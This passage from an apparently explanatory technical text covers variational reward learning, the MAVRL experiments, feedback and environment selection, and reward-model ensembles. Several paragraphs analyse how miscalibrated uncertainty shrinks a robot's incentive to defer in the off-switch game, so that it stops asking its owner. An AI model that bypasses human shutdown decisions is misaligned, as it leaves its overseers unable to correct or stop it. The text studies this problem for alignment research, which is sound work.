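where q is the encoder's distribution and the sum runs over the kinds of feedback. The objective rewards the encoder for explaining the feedback and penalises it for straying from the prior. Its last term, L, keeps the two networks consistent. If an action has a long-term value of 5, the next one has a value of 4 and the discount factor is 0.9, then the reward for the step should be near 5 − 3.6 = 1.4.

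The first two terms come from an identity. For any q,

log P(feedback) = E[log P(feedback | R)] − KL(q ‖ prior) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

The left side doesn't depend on q, so raising the first two terms on the right must lower the last one, which measures how far q is from the true posterior. This works without calculating the sum over rewards.

### How close the approximation is to a posterior

The result differs from the true posterior in ways that matter for deference. If λ_KL is not 1, the identity no longer applies. Without the consistency term or any restriction on the form of q, the best q would be proportional to the likelihood raised to the power 1/λ_KL, times the prior. A λ_KL of 0.1 therefore has the same effect as counting every answer ten times. Baur and colleagues searched values between 0.001 and 2 and report that performance was stable over a broad range, but a policy can perform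 well even if the spread of the belief is wrong.

The encoder also treats the uncertainty at each state as independent of the uncertainty at every other state. Suppose the household robot is unsure how much the owner minds it crossing each square of rug, with a standard deviation of 0.5 per square, and its route crosses 25 squares. The owner's attitude is the same for every square, so the standard deviation for the crossing should be 12.5. Under the encoder's assumption of independence, the errors partly cancel and the standard deviation is only 2.5.

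Suppose also that the crossing looks worth 5 on average and the owner never makes mistakes. In the off-switch game, the robot's incentive to wait for the owner's decision is 2.9 with the right standard deviation and 0.02 with the wrong one. With the wrong one, the robot would stop asking if asking reduced its reward by more than 0.02. The mean reward is the same in both cases, so tests of the robot's task performance wouldn't detect the problem.

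### What the MAVRL experiments tested

Baur and colleagues used three grid worlds, two tasks of swinging or balancing a pole, and Lunar Lander. The table compares joint inference with averaging separately learned rewards. On its scale, a policy trained on the true reward scores 100 and random behaviour scores 0.

| Task | Score, separate rewards averaged | Score, joint inference | Time for sampling | Time for MAVRL |
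|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with sparse rewards | 94.1 | 100.0 | 154 s | 4.5 s |
| Grid with a cliff | 54.9 | 100.0 | 156 s | 4.9 s |
| Grid with a trap | 47.3 | 95.3 | 155 s | 4.6 s |
| Lunar Lander | 59.9 | 93.5 | Intractable | 46.5 s |

The method performed at least as well as sampling on the grids and used about a thirtieth of the computing time. This is good evidence that joint inference can be fast. But the networks had only two layers and didn't need graphics processors, so the timings are weak evidence about speed at the scale of a language model.

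The experiments also don't show whether keeping a full belief helped. The researchers trained each policy on the learned reward estimate and didn't use the uncertainty to choose questions, plan cautiously or defer. They compared joint inference with separate rewards, but not with a single reward fitted to the same joint likelihoods. Such a reward might have scored just as well. The gains over averaging therefore support combining feedback through likelihoods, which a designer can do without keeping a posterior.

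In another test, they learned the reward, changed the environment, and then trained new policies on that reward. They made actions more random in two of the grids, changed the lengths of a double pendulum, and added wind and stronger gravity to Lunar Lander. In the grids and the pendulum task, rewards learned from all kinds of feedback together held up better than rewards learned from one kind. Policies that copied demonstrations did badly in Lunar Lander as conditions got harder, which favours learning a reward over imitation.

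The method could score well without finding the true reward. On the grid with a cliff, the full combination scored 100, but the reward it learned was 0.48 away from the true one, on a scale where 0 means equivalent and 1 means opposite. As in the room without a rug, many rewards lead to the same behaviour until circumstances change.

The value of stops depended on whether they were added to other feedback or replaced it. In the main experiments, adding stops to one other kind of feedback improved the score in 15 of 18 cases. On the grid with a trap, for instance, adding stops to demonstrations raised the score from 46.5 to 84.9. But the grid experiments added 256 stops to a single demonstration, 64 comparisons or 64 ratings, so the learner also had much more data.

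Including stops lowered the score in eight of nine cases on the grids when the total was fixed at 64 pieces of feedback. On the grid with sparse rewards, comparisons alone scored 70, while a mixture of comparisons and stops scored 15. Some of the other drops were small enough to be noise, and the results for the control tasks were mixed. The researchers also chose the settings for these experiments using the true reward of the resulting policy, which a designer still trying to learn that reward couldn't do.

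The main experiments are more relevant to a robot already in use, because people will press the switch when they need to, which provides evidence without anyone having to ask for it. A designer who can ask people for only 64 judgements should ask for something other than stops. Simulated people gave all of this feedback, including the stops.

### Choosing the feedback and the environment

Combining kinds of feedback doesn't always help. When Metz and colleagues averaged six rewards, each trained on a different kind of feedback, the combined reward matched the best single kind in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. In Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, it did no better than the average single kind. They also gave more weight to rewards whose predictions varied less across an ensemble of models, but they acknowledge that these uncertainty estimates may be badly calibrated. Their preliminary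 experiments suggested that a few well-chosen kinds work better together than all six.

Larian and colleagues' 2026 teaching study helps explain which kinds of feedback to choose. Demonstrations had an early lead over comparisons, but it shrank as the amount of feedback grew from one piece to 20. A single demonstration left only a narrow range of possible rewards, and more demonstrations changed little. Comparisons started with a wide range and had nearly caught up by 15 to 20 pieces. The benefit of more corrections and stops levelled off while many rewards were still possible, because new ones mostly repeated what earlier ones had shown.

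A single environment can leave the reward ambiguous no matter how much feedback people give in it, so the researchers developed a method that chooses environments as well as feedback. It lists every constraint on the reward that feedback in the training environments could provide. It then picks the environment that adds the most uncovered constraints, and repeats this until the chosen environments cover them all. Finally, it selects individual pieces of feedback in the same way.

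They tested this on two sets of 50 simulated environments, holding out ten from each. Rewards learned from the selected feedback led to almost no regret in the held-out environments, while those learned from the same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to noticeable regret. In rooms with lava, the method needed an average of 5.5 environments for demonstrations, 7.5 for comparisons and 12 for stops. In one set of 50 lava rooms that they mapped in detail, mean regret was zero for comparisons, corrections and demonstrations but 0.188 for stops.

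This learner kept no posterior. It found one reward that satisfied the constraints by a wide margin, so the results show that a single reward can generalise well if the feedback is good enough. But a simulated teacher selected that feedback, and the teacher knew the true reward and never erred. A robot that has to choose its own questions doesn't know the true reward, and needs a belief about it or some substitute for one.

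### Larger reward spaces and language models

The assistance game in *AssistanceZero* has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters, chosen to resemble the goals people have when they work with an assistant. No computer could list a separate probability for each one, so *AssistanceZero* builds on methods for solving large games and on models of human behaviour.

A compact belief is possible only if the goals share some structure. Suppose a goal is a building made of 400 blocks, each of one of ten kinds, which gives 10⁴⁰⁰ possible buildings. An assistant that keeps separate probabilities for each block needs only 4,000 numbers. But if it knows that the person wants exactly one door, either on the left or on the right, it can only record a probability of 0.5 for each position. Because it treats the two positions as independent, it then gives a probability of 0.25 to a building with two doors and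 0.25 to one with none. Its belief no longer includes the fact that there is exactly one door, which would have made "Left or right?" the obvious question to ask.

Baur and colleagues cite Cai and others (2025), who extended an earlier version of their variational approach to reward models built on transformers, the type of network behind language models. They also cite Poddar and others (2024), who use variational inference to capture how rewards differ between users. A designer has to distinguish those differences from uncertainty caused by too little data. If half of users want short answers and half want long ones, more data about the population won't settle what the next user wants, but asking that user might.

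An ensemble is a simpler substitute for a posterior. The designer trains several reward models on the same comparisons, perhaps from different random starting points, and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Suppose three models value the robot's quicker route at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the route behind the television at 4, −2 and −6. A robot that judges each route by its lowest value always takes the quicker one, whereas the penalty with λ = 2 led it to do so only 41% of the time. But the models won't necessarily disagree about a route that is missing from the comparisons. If all three happen to value it at about 4, the ensemble is as wrong as a single model and shows almost no uncertainty. Unlike a posterior, an ensemble has no prior to keep a range of rewards plausible where the comparisons provide no information.

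Uncertainty in a reward model also has a limited effect on deference, because designers usually use the reward model only during training. An ensemble of reward models can discourage the system from learning behaviour on which the models disagree, but the trained system doesn't necessarily represent that disagreement. When a user tells it to stop, it may have no belief about the reward to update. To defer in the way the off-switch game describes, it would need to represent its uncertainty when making decisions. Otherwise its response to a shutdown command depends on what it learned in training, or on a separate mechanism that stops it.
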